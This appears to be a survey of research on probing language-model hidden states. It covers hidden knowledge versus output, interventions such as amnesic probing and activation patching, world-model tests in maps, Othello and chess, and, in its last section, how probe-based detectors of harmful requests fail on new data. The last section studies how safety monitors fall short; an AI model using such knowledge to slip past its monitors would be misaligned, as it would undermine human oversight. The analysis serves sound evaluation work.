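The 8B model did worse than the 4B model in free answers because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. Villuri and colleagues say that reading the model's margin with a fitted threshold repairs this, raising its score from 85% to 94%. The threshold adds nothing here, since restricting the model to YES or NO gives 94.3% without one.

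The probe's advantage over the margin shrinks from 0.076 at 0.6B to 0.010 and 0.008 in the larger models, which is still slightly more than chance would explain. The probe correctly answered 52 of the 82 questions that the 4B model got wrong. But its overall accuracy was only 95.0%, so it must also have missed about 30 questions that the model got right.

### Miscalibration, misalignment and absence

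Villuri and colleagues use the AUC of the margin and the AUC of a probe to distinguish three reasons why a model's answers can be no better than chance.

| Case | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | High | High | A new threshold, or worked examples |
| Misalignment | About 0.5 | High | Only access to the hidden states |
| Absence | Low | Low | Neither |

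In misalignment, the hidden states separate right from wrong answers along a direction that the readout ignores, much as the readout in the bird example gives too little weight to shape. Qwen3-0.6B on the logic task is mostly a case of miscalibration, and a small amount of misalignment accounts for the probe's extra 0.076.

Villuri and colleagues built a maze task to test whether the method can also detect when the answer is absent from the hidden states. An ant starts at the origin and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two units up, and the model judges whether a statement about its final position is true. Every false position is the true end point of another ant's path, so the statement alone doesn't reveal whether it is true, and a probe given only the statement scored exactly 0.500.

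Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. With four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, so there was little for a probe to detect. With two or three moves, the margin's AUC was 0.587 and the probe's was 0.704. That gap of 0.118 is the largest sign of misalignment in the study, although the probe was far from reliable.

A linear probe can miss information, so its failure is stronger evidence that the information is absent when the same probe succeeds on a comparable model. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison for Cloe, a model made by converting an existing one to three-valued weights. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, the original model answered 44.7% correctly and a probe on its final layer 43.8%. Cloe answered 24.3% correctly and its probe 26.2%, both near the 25% expected from guessing. The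 conversion seems to have removed the information, or at least its linear form, so a better readout would not recover it.

Misalignment has more support on multiple-choice questions. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) locate one subspace of the hidden states that predicts the correct answer and another that predicts the model's own answer. Aligning the two subspaces while the model runs narrowed the knowledge-prediction gap across several benchmarks. Villuri and colleagues object that researchers should first check how much correcting the output scores would narrow such a gap.

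Similarly, *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) fits one probe to whether a maths problem is solvable and another to whether the model calls it solvable. Both probes worked, and the second worked better in every model. The paper treats a low cosine similarity between the two probes' directions as evidence that the model represents the two things separately. That inference is risky because two directions can have a low cosine similarity and still rank examples in nearly the same order. In Villuri and colleagues' 4B model, the readout direction had a cosine of only 0.26 with the difference between the average valid and invalid states, yet it separated the two classes as well as the best probe did.

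Two of the failures in Villuri and colleagues' experiments fall outside the three cases. In one, the 8B model tended to leave out the answer word. In the other, the prompt asked for "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it did not, and with one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03. Reversing the model's answers would raise the AUC to 0.97, but shifting the threshold could not help.

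### Hidden factual knowledge

The best-known claims about hidden knowledge concern facts a model has to recall. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues probed a model's hidden states at the words in its response that state the answer. They found that these states contain information about whether the answer is true, and they used the probe to pick the best of 30 answers the model had generated to the same question. In some cases the hidden states favoured the correct answer even though the model's output was wrong.

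Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this into a definition. For each question, take every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer. A scoring method's knowledge of the fact is

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

Apart from ties, K is the AUC within a single question. A model has hidden knowledge if some score computed from its hidden states gives a clearly higher average K than every score computed from its output probabilities.

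Gekhman and colleagues compared a linear probe with three output scores: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. They asked three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was not among them.

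The probe had the highest K in all 12 combinations of model and question type. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best output score, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best output score, so the gap would be much larger without it.

In one example, the question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Six candidate answers formed eight pairs. The probability of generating the answer ranked three pairs correctly, P(True) ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight. But the probe gave its top answer, "Volvo Buses", a probability of only 0.465, so it would have rejected every answer if used as a yes-or-no classifier.

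A threshold offset can't explain these results, because K depends only on the order of the scores. The results therefore limit how far one can extend Villuri and colleagues' conclusion that most hidden knowledge is already in the output. Their evidence comes from checking logical conclusions that are in the prompt, whereas Gekhman and colleagues tested facts stored in the weights. But Gekhman and colleagues' comparison was uneven, because the probe learned from labelled answers to the same four types of question, while the output scores had no training. P(True) also gave the correct answer "Volvo Buses" and the wrong answer "BMW Group" the same score of 0.980, and K counts this tie as an error.

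On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above all the wrong ones even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. Using the probe to choose among those attempts therefore can't correct the model on these questions. Averaged over the three models, the usual method of always taking the most likely next word gave the right answer 21.2% of the time, and letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. If the samples had always included the correct answer, the probe's choice would have been right 32.0% of the time.

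P(True) and the YES–NO margin use only one or two of a model's output scores, and the others may hold more information. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked models that process images and text whether a picture contained a certain object. Linear probes on the two highest scores recovered mainly properties that affect the answer, such as how much noise the picture contained. Probes on more scores could also recover details that were not in the question, such as a sphere's size and material when the question gave only its colour. Comparing hidden states with the margin alone may therefore overstate how much information is missing from the output.

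### Clues in the text of the answer

When a model writes its own answer, a probe on the finished text can succeed without detecting hidden knowledge, because wrong answers may look different from right ones. To test this, Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusions themselves and compared probes with a classifier that used ten features of the visible text, such as its length, format and completeness.

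When correctness was judged by keyword matching, the text features had an AUC of 0.870 on new data and the probe had 0.856. The text features did even better when two stronger language models judged the answers. For the 4B model, they scored 0.947 under a strict standard and 0.970 under a lenient one, compared with 0.818 and 0.837 for the probe. The models' errors were mostly fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are easy to recognise from the text. Before the model began to answer, four measures of the question's difficulty predicted success better than any probe.

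Labels from keyword matching can add to the problem. They depend partly on which words an answer contains, so any features that reflect those words will seem to predict correctness. Under the strict standard, the judges cut the share of answers labelled correct from 15.7% to 5.5%.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about detectors of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Response length alone often worked as well as more elaborate methods, or better. Wrong answers tended to be longer in that study, whereas many in Villuri and colleagues' task were fragments, so the useful clue seems to vary between tasks.

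Response length doesn't always explain a probe's success. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), a probe detected unsupported statements with an AUC of 0.894, compared with 0.664 for length alone. Comparing only responses of similar length lowered the probe's AUC to 0.881. Other visible features might still explain the result. Moreover, the probe read the hidden states of a second model, which had not written the responses. Its success therefore shows that a model reading a text can detect unsupported statements, but not that the hidden states of the model that wrote the responses held anything its output lacked.

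A better reply is to design the test so that a probe can infer little from the text and the question alone. Gekhman and colleagues rank short answers to the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions can't help the probe, although the wording of an answer still could. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* pairs each problem with a copy that contains one wrong intermediate answer, so a probe can't tell the two apart by their difficulty. Villuri and colleagues tested their ten features on their own task, not on the data from earlier studies, so their result gives reason to doubt those studies but doesn't refute them.

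In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) sorted requests into eight classes according to whether they needed outside information, further processing or an action that changes something. Probes on four models identified the right class for 92.5% to 94.8% of the test requests. As a control, the probes were also tested on a separate set of 220 requests whose wording pointed to the wrong class. For example, one request was for the number of cables listed in a report titled "Current Stock", but it already gave the number, so no search was necessary. On this set, the probes beat the best text-only classifier by 20 to 24 percentage points.

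The same models did much worse when Choo and colleagues asked them to name the class in words, with four examples in the prompt. Choo and colleagues interpret this as a gap between what the hidden states contain and what the models express. Much of the drop could instead arise because the probes had far more examples to learn from. They learned from 1,600 labelled requests, and the classes follow conventions that a model might not guess, such as treating "find a hotel" as a search even when the user obviously intends to book.

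### Correct values behind wrong answers

A model can also fail to repeat something in its prompt. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave models prompts that set one key to "apple" and another to "banana", with filler text after each, and then asked for the first key's value. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B was right 20% of the time. The researchers fitted a probe to its final hidden states from the trials in which it named a wrong value. The probe identified the correct value in 74% of these trials, compared with 2% for guessing among about 50 words. With 512 tokens of filler, the model was never right, but the probe identified the correct value in 39% of the errors.

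Karim and colleagues describe the value as present but not used. However, they trained their probe on the model's errors, which gave it an advantage over the readout. If the model tended to name the most recent value, the probe could learn to correct for this, while the readout had to use the same weights for every prompt. With 1,024 tokens of filler, repeating the correct value every 128 tokens raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400. This is a useful remedy, but it also puts the value close to the question, so the result doesn't show that the original hidden states held the value.

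Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, explain why a probe's success on errors can't show that the output scores lack the answer. Let Z be the correct value, R the final hidden state, S the list of output scores and Ẑ the value with the highest score. The model computes S from R and Ẑ from S, so the remaining uncertainty about Z can only grow:

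H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ).

Comparing a probe's answer with the model's covers two steps at once, from hidden state to scores and from scores to answer. Suppose the correct answer Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the hidden state R equals Z. The score for 0 is always 0 and the score for 1 is Z − 2, which is either −2 or −1, so the model always answers 0. A probe on R corrects every error, but so would a decoder that uses the score for 1.

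Ravulapalli and Chadha then tested public training snapshots of the language model Pythia-1.4B on a task with six assignments in each prompt. After 1,000 training steps, the model was right in 70 of 400 trials, about as many as expected from guessing. A probe found the correct value in 23% of the trials the model got wrong. By the end of training, the model was right in 128 trials, and the probe found the correct value in 83% of the rest. In about a third of the model's errors where the probe was right, the model had given the correct value a probability of at least one in six, the chance of picking it at random.

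To test whether information was lost between the final hidden state and the output scores for the 25 possible values, the researchers fitted a decoder to each. On the fully trained model's errors, the two decoders did about equally well, with 14% accuracy from the state and 18% from the scores, so the study found no sign of a loss. This evidence is weak because each decoder had only 20 training examples per value and was tested on a new prompt format, and both did poorly.

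Hidden states do not always favour the correct value. *Legible Failures* (2026) describes versions of the task in which a later instruction replaces an assignment, or an assignment holds only in part of the prompt. When Pythia-1.4B answered these versions wrongly, probes did little better than picking one of the values in the prompt. Even when a probe can find the correct value, intervening on the hidden states may not correct the error.

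### All the facts but no valid combination

In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) studied a case where a model can read every fact it needs and still gets the answer wrong. They showed vision-language models a grid of cards. Each card gave an item's cost, weight, colour and compatibility with other items. The models had to choose a set of items that satisfied several constraints, and each puzzle had only one valid solution.

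Gemma-3-27B read every card correctly when it saw them one at a time, but solved only 19.75% of the eight-card puzzles. Choosing three cards at random would solve one in 56, or 1.8%. The gap remained when the reading test showed the whole grid. Qwen2.5-VL-3B read every card correctly in 362 of the 400 eight-card puzzles and solved 5.8% of those. The larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B found three described cards in the grid 97.5% of the time but chose a valid set only 12.25% of the time, so the difficulty lies mostly in combining facts about the cards.

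Dai and colleagues fitted linear probes to the last hidden state before the answer. In the four models they compared, probes that predicted whether an item belonged to the solution had an average AUC of 0.69 to 0.73 on the eight-card grids. Probes that predicted whether the model would answer correctly reached only 0.52 to 0.61.

An AUC of about 0.7 for single items is well short of solving the puzzle, because one wrong item makes the whole set invalid, so Dai and colleagues don't claim that the models had found the solution internally. Probes for each item's cost or colour would also score well on these models, but their scores wouldn't show whether the model had computed which items go together.

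## Information that a probe finds but the network does not act on

A hidden state can contain information that has no effect on the network's output. In the bird example, setting the readout's weight on shape to zero would make the network ignore shape. A probe could still use shape to predict the type of bird as accurately as before.

Let g be the part of the network that turns a hidden state h into an output, and let v be the direction that a probe has learned. The probe's score depends on v · h. The network uses this information only if changing v · h changes g(h). Fitting the probe doesn't show whether it does, because the fitting never involves g. To find out, a researcher has to alter h and run the rest of the network.

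Barez and colleagues distinguish two ways of testing whether a network uses the information a probe finds. Amnesic probing removes the information and measures how much the output changes. Activation patching swaps in the hidden state from a different input to test whether the swapped information is enough to produce the behaviour.

### Properties that the task never required

Before these interventions became common, many researchers took a high probe score as evidence that a network relied on a property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training networks on data where the property could not help. From the 392,702 training pairs in MultiNLI, a benchmark on whether one sentence follows from another, they kept the 69,652 in which both sentences had a past-tense main verb. Tense was then the same in every example, so it couldn't help distinguish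 the classes. They also trained networks on an equally large sample with mixed tenses, then probed both sets of networks for tense on other sentences. They repeated the experiment for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object.

The probe's scores hardly differed between past-tense and mixed training. In a recurrent network that averages its hidden states over the sentence, the probe identified tense 82.8% of the time after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training, where guessing gives 50%. For the subject's number, the scores were 78.8% and 79.5%. The probe had a hidden layer of 200 units, so it was not linear. However, the words that signalled the property differed between its training and test sentences, so it could not have succeeded simply by memorising them.

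Most of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the network started from random vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

This design has a weakness, because training a network only on past-tense sentences neither rewards it for encoding tense nor pushes it to discard tense. Ravichander and colleagues therefore added an artificial task in which the irrelevant property varied. The network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b, and the researchers inserted the letter c at a random later position in half of the strings. A probe identified which strings contained a c with accuracy far above chance. Its accuracy fell when they made the network's hidden layer smaller, while the network's accuracy on the task stayed the same, so networks may keep irrelevant information partly because they have room for it.

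### Removing a property from BERT

Training a network on data where a property is useless can't show whether the network uses that property when it is useful. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested for such use directly in BERT.

1. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the property from the last hidden layer.
2. Remove the directions that this classifier uses. For a single direction w, this replaces h with h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w.
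3. Fit a new classifier to what remains and repeat, until the classifier is at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered hidden states to BERT's output layer and measure how often it predicts the right word.

Removing any large part of a hidden state can do damage, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. BERT's hidden states have 768 dimensions, and its word accuracy before any removal was 94%. All scores in the table are percentages, and the figure in brackets is the score a probe would get by always guessing the most common label.

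| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 (11.4) | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 (13.2) | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 (31.8) | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 (86.1) | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.2 | 93.8 |
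| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 (58.5) | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of information that a probe can find but the network doesn't use. A probe found them about 84% of the time, but removing this information didn't hurt the network's word prediction at all. The network does use part-of-speech information, since removing it did much more damage than removing random directions.

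Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations matter too, because removing information about them lowered accuracy by 87 points. That conclusion is weak, since removing 738 random directions out of 768 lowered accuracy by 82 points. In a second control, they gave the correct label back to the network as an extra input and retrained its output layer. This restored accuracy to at least 92.7% for the other properties but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the procedure had also removed other useful information.

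Probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage done by removing a property. The comparison covered only six properties, so it could easily have missed a real correlation, but the phrase boundaries are enough to show that a high probe score doesn't guarantee that the network uses the property.

The result also depends on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict, as it could in the experiment above. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and removing information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, while removing random directions lowered it by less than half a point. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly when it has to guess a word. It may also use them in earlier layers, which an intervention on the last layer can't detect.

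*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) sets out two requirements for an intervention. It should be complete, meaning that it fully changes the target property, and selective, meaning that it leaves other properties alone. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), a probe on a later layer can often recover a property that researchers removed from an earlier one with the linear method, so the removal was incomplete. The two requirements can conflict, because more powerful methods may remove more of the target property but also risk more damage to other properties.

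### Counting objects in pictures

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares probes with activation patching in a vision transformer that counts objects. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and represents each patch as a vector, called a token. An extra token, called CLS, gathers information from the whole image and feeds the final classifier. The images contained one to ten black shapes, which were squares that filled one patch or rectangles that filled three. The network counted the shapes correctly in every test image.

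One image contains shapes A and B, and a second contains only A. The network answers 2 for the first and 1 for the second. Huang and Chang found that copying B's tokens from the first image into the second changed the second answer to 2 if they did it in an early layer. Copying A's token also changed the answer to 2 in the middle layers, even though A looks the same in both images. By that stage, A's token must contain some information about the rest of the image.

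They then fitted linear probes to single tokens to predict the total count.

| Token | Layers | Can a probe decode the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Middle | Weakly | Yes |
| Object | Final | Yes, over 90% | No |
| CLS | Middle | Yes, over 90% | No |
| CLS | Final | Yes | Yes |

The architecture explains part of the mismatch. Tokens exchange information only through attention, and only the CLS token feeds the classifier, so whatever the object tokens contain after the last attention step can't affect the answer. For the CLS token in the middle layers, Huang and Chang suggest that later layers are still adding information from the object tokens, which could cancel the effect of a patch. The failed patch therefore shows only that changing the count in the CLS token at that stage isn't enough to change the answer, and the network may still use that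 count.

The object tokens in the middle layers push the answer in the right direction without specifying the exact count, which fits their weak probe score. In one test, Huang and Chang copied a rectangle's tokens from an image with three shapes into an image with only the rectangle. The answer rose from 1 to 2 but never reached 3. The probe score may also understate what the tokens encode, since the probe was linear and had about 750 training examples for 768 features.

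### Features that a probe weights heavily and features that change the answer

Even when a network uses the direction a probe has found, the components that contribute most to the probe's weights need not be the ones that drive the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined this in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a nine-billion-parameter language model. The researchers told the model to judge factual statements "True" or "False" and to answer wrongly. A linear probe at layer 20 separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

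To break the probe's direction w into parts, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of many simpler features:

h ≈ f₁ d₁ + f₂ d₂ + … + f_k d_k.

Here k is 16,384, d_i is the direction of feature i, and f_i is how active the feature is on a given input, which is zero for most features. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by |w · d_i|, the alignment between the feature and the probe. They then ranked them by the gradient of the model's True–False logit margin with respect to f_i, which estimates how sensitive the answer is to the feature. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings, although chance would give about two.

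They then removed sets of 16 features by subtracting each f_i d_i from the hidden state and counted how often the model's answer flipped. The last column gives the relative change in the probe's score.

| What they removed | Answers flipped | Change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Features that contribute most to the probe's score on real inputs | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
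| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's score three times as much as removing the features high in both rankings, but flipped half as many of the model's answers. The size of the change to the hidden state doesn't explain this, because removing the aligned features took away 13.9% of its length, compared with 5.7% for the others. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time.

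The random control is less informative because most features of a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any one input, so subtracting 16 random ones barely changes the hidden state. The random set has as many features as the other sets, but subtracting it does not produce a change of the same size.

Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of answers. The most effective set of 16 features also came from the probe, through a procedure that accounted for how active each feature was and did not use the model's answers. These results don't support reading the paper's title to mean that the probe found something irrelevant to the model. Judging a feature only by its alignment with the probe would be a mistake, because a well-aligned feature that is rarely active can't have much effect.

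The abstract's comparison of up to 27% with 6% also makes the gap look larger than it usually was. The 27% comes from removing 54 features. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, removing features that ranked high in both rankings flipped 12.2% of answers, and removing the same number that ranked high only in the probe's ranking flipped 8.5%.

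They also point out that in a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, which they take as a sign of a consistent causal effect. Much of that imbalance arises because the model initially answered "True" 710 times. The changes affected 12% of the initial "True" answers and 4% of the initial "False" answers.

### States that no input would produce

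Interventions have their own problem because they can put a network into a state that no real input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this is common. They also found that altered states differed measurably from natural ones for three widely used intervention methods. For example, suppose the hidden states of one class fill a circle of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost point gives a new point √2 r from the centre, outside the circle.

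An unnatural state can produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues construct a small network to show this. Its hidden state has four numbers, and the next layer has three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network answers "A" if any unit is active and "B" otherwise.

| Hidden state | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
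| A, first case: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, second case: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, first case: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, second case: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first case, after the intervention: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |

The intervention adds the difference between the average A state and the average B state, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The answer switches to "A", but the switch happens entirely through unit 3, which no natural state activates. The switch therefore doesn't show that the network distinguishes the classes along this direction.

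Some unnatural states are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W, an intervention that adds a vector v with Wv = 0 does not change the result. Other changes look harmless in one context but alter the answer in another, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in several contexts and reporting how far they move the hidden states. They also propose a training penalty that keeps altered states close to natural ones. In a synthetic test, it cut the distance between the distributions of altered and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering the intervention's accuracy. They acknowledge that a smaller distance reduces the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it.

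The objection is serious for grammatical relations in BERT, where the intervention removed 96% of the dimensions. It matters less for phrase boundaries, because an unnatural state is more likely to disrupt the output than to leave it unchanged. In Gemma, the valid answers and small changes are reassuring, but they don't rule out hidden pathways, since the small network above also gives a valid answer.

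### Street maps

Another way to test whether a network uses a property is to check, without changing its hidden states, whether it behaves as if it tracked that property. This works well for games and maps, where the rules are known exactly.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each training sequence gives a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "east". The training data did not include the map itself, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes under varying traffic, and a third on random walks. All three chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time.

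Vafa and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the last layer to predict the current intersection, and added two tests of behaviour.

- **Sequence compression** takes two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination. The same directions are possible from there, so the model should accept the same continuations after both routes. A continuation counts as accepted if the model gives every step a probability above 1%.
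- **Sequence distinction** takes routes that lead to two different situations, so that some continuations are possible in one but not in the other. Recall is the share of these real differences that the model respects. Precision is the share of the differences it makes that are real.

They also tested the models with detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one and let the model continue. The table gives all results in percent.

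| | Shortest routes | Routes with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 91 | 92 | 99 |
| Compression | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Distinction, precision | 35 | 37 | 99 |
| Distinction, recall | 20 | 24 | 100 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99 | 96 | 99 |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour per step | 69 | 52 | 99 |
| Valid routes, 10% chance | 8 | 3 | 100 |
| Valid routes, 75% chance | 0 | 0 | 74 |

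For the model trained on shortest routes, a probe finds the right intersection 91% of the time, yet the model handles detours poorly. Its training sequences average about 40 steps, so a 1% chance of a detour at each step puts at least one detour in roughly a third of routes. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the model fail.

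A probe can score well despite this because it can ignore most of the hidden state. Two routes to the same corner may produce hidden states that agree in the directions the probe uses but differ in others, and the model's readout may depend on those others. Low reverse predictivity would be a warning sign of this. Testing a state probe on ordinary routes therefore does not show whether the model's next turns depend on the decoded location, or whether the model treats different routes to that location alike. It also doesn't test the model in situations that ordinary routes rarely reach.

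Testing only one step ahead isn't enough either. The random-walk model scores 100% on compression when the test considers only the next turn, but 50% when it considers full continuations.

The compression test is strict, however. Vafa and colleagues sample 30 continuations after one route, and the model fails if it gives any step in any of them a probability below 1% after the other route. A model can therefore score 10% while getting fewer than 90% of continuations wrong. The random-walk model scored only 50% but coped well with all but the heaviest detours, so the distinction test was the better guide to robustness in this small comparison.

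Vafa and colleagues got similar results for the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games and one trained on synthetic games did about equally well on legal moves and state probes, but their compression scores were 0% and 98% respectively. When each move the model chose had a 10% chance of being replaced by another legal move, the championship model completed 5% of games without an error and the synthetic model completed 97%.

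### Chess against an adversary

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, object that the compression and distinction tests depend on an arbitrary probability threshold. They instead have an opponent play legal chess moves chosen to make the model break the rules. They trained 24 small transformers on lists of moves from random games or from games played by people and chess engines. They added a linear board probe to the training of half the models, so that these models learned to predict both the next move and the piece on every square.

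The table compares two models trained on ten million random games. An attack succeeds if the model makes an illegal move or wrongly signals that the game is over.

| | Trained on moves only | Trained on moves and board |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves in ordinary games | 99.86% | 99.85% |
| Squares that the probe gets right | 95.5% | 100.0% |
| Success of an opponent that seeks illegal replies | 97.2% | 97.6% |
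| Success of an opponent that plays at random | 67.3% | 69.9% |
| Success of an opponent that seeks probe errors | 54.1% | 52.8% |

Training the model to represent the board made the board perfectly decodable in ordinary games but did not make the model more reliable. The opponent that tried to confuse the probe raised the probe's error rate, but it was worse at inducing illegal moves than an opponent that played at random. When it did induce an illegal move from the model trained on moves and board, that move was legal on the board the probe decoded only 5% of the time. If the model had been choosing its moves from the decoded board, most of its illegal moves should have been legal on it.

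Some of the opponents' successes reflect less badly on the model than they seem to. The strongest opponent forced an illegal move in about 45% of games against the model trained only on moves. In another 50%, the model wrongly declared the game over.

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models, the decoded board plays no causal role in choosing the next move. They are probably right about the layer they probed, but it is the last one, followed only by a linear readout. Working out legal moves from a board takes more than one linear step, so a model that used the board would have to do so in earlier layers. By the last layer, the board could be a leftover, like the count in the final object tokens of the vision transformer. Balogh and Jelasity also didn't alter the board information in the hidden states to see whether the moves changed. They cite earlier work on Othello models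 in which researchers argued for a causal connection between linear board probes and the model's function.

The paper also reports that the gradients of the probe's loss and the next-move loss are almost perpendicular, with cosine similarities of at most 0.034. This adds little evidence, since two random directions in 768-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about that size.

The adversarial games show clearly that a model can do well on ordinary sequences and still fail often on others. The model trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess seemed the most robust, with the strongest opponent succeeding in just under 40% of games that began with openings from the model's training data. When games began instead with 20 random legal moves, the same opponent succeeded in 67% of them, and after 60 random moves it succeeded in 86%.

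## Probes that fail when the data change

A probe's weights stay fixed after fitting, so it can fail on new data for two reasons. It may have relied on a shortcut, such as the background in the bird example, which now misleads it even though the encoder still represents the shape. Even a probe that relied on the core feature can fail if the encoder represents the label along a different direction for the new inputs, or hardly represents it at all.

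### Harmful requests

Probes need very little compute to run, which makes them attractive as detectors of harmful requests to language models. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested how well such detectors work on new data. For each of seven models, they fitted a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to the last hidden state at the end of each request. The harmless training requests came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. On held-out requests from the same collections, accuracy was above 98% for every model.

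The next test used three unseen collections: Dolly, which contains only harmless instructions, and HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of requests that each probe flagged as harmful, first after training with BeaverTailsEval and then after training with ForbiddenQuestions. A perfect probe would flag 0% of Dolly and 100% of the other two.

| Model | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
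|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.4 / 9.4 | 29.5 / 7.5 | 34.2 / 11.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20.8 / 10.2 | 16.5 / 0.0 | 21.7 / 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.0 / 5.8 | 29.0 / 7.5 | 41.7 / 15.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.4 / 5.4 | 13.0 / 0.5 | 16.7 / 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.6 / 4.8 | 10.5 / 0.5 | 12.1 / 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.0 / 11.0 | 30.5 / 2.0 | 43.4 / 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.4 / 5.2 | 21.0 / 2.5 | 36.2 / 6.9 |

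Wang and colleagues report these results as accuracies, which fall as low as 0.0% on HarmBench. Because each unseen collection contains only one class, accuracy can't distinguish between two faults. The probe may rank harmful requests no higher than harmless ones, or it may rank them higher but have its threshold in the wrong place, as in Qwen3-0.6B.

The Llama-3.1-8B probe trained with BeaverTailsEval flagged 14% of Dolly and 29% of HarmBench. Every flagged HarmBench request ranks above every unflagged Dolly instruction, so the AUC is at least 0.29 × 0.86 = 0.25. Every unflagged HarmBench request ranks below every flagged Dolly instruction, so the AUC is at most 1 − 0.71 × 0.14 = 0.90. Any AUC between these bounds would fit the published numbers.

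A misplaced threshold can't be the whole problem, because in 9 of the 14 combinations the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly instructions than of the harmful HarmBench requests.

### Words and phrasing

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first tested how well the classes could be separated without hidden states. They trained naive Bayes classifiers on n-grams, which here are single words and runs of two or three words. Such a classifier only adds up how typical each n-gram is of either class. With one- and two-word n-grams, it reached 84% to 100% accuracy in-distribution, usually more than 95%. The two classes therefore differ so much in vocabulary that a high in-distribution score is no evidence that a probe has learned anything deeper, although this doesn't show that the probes use the same words.

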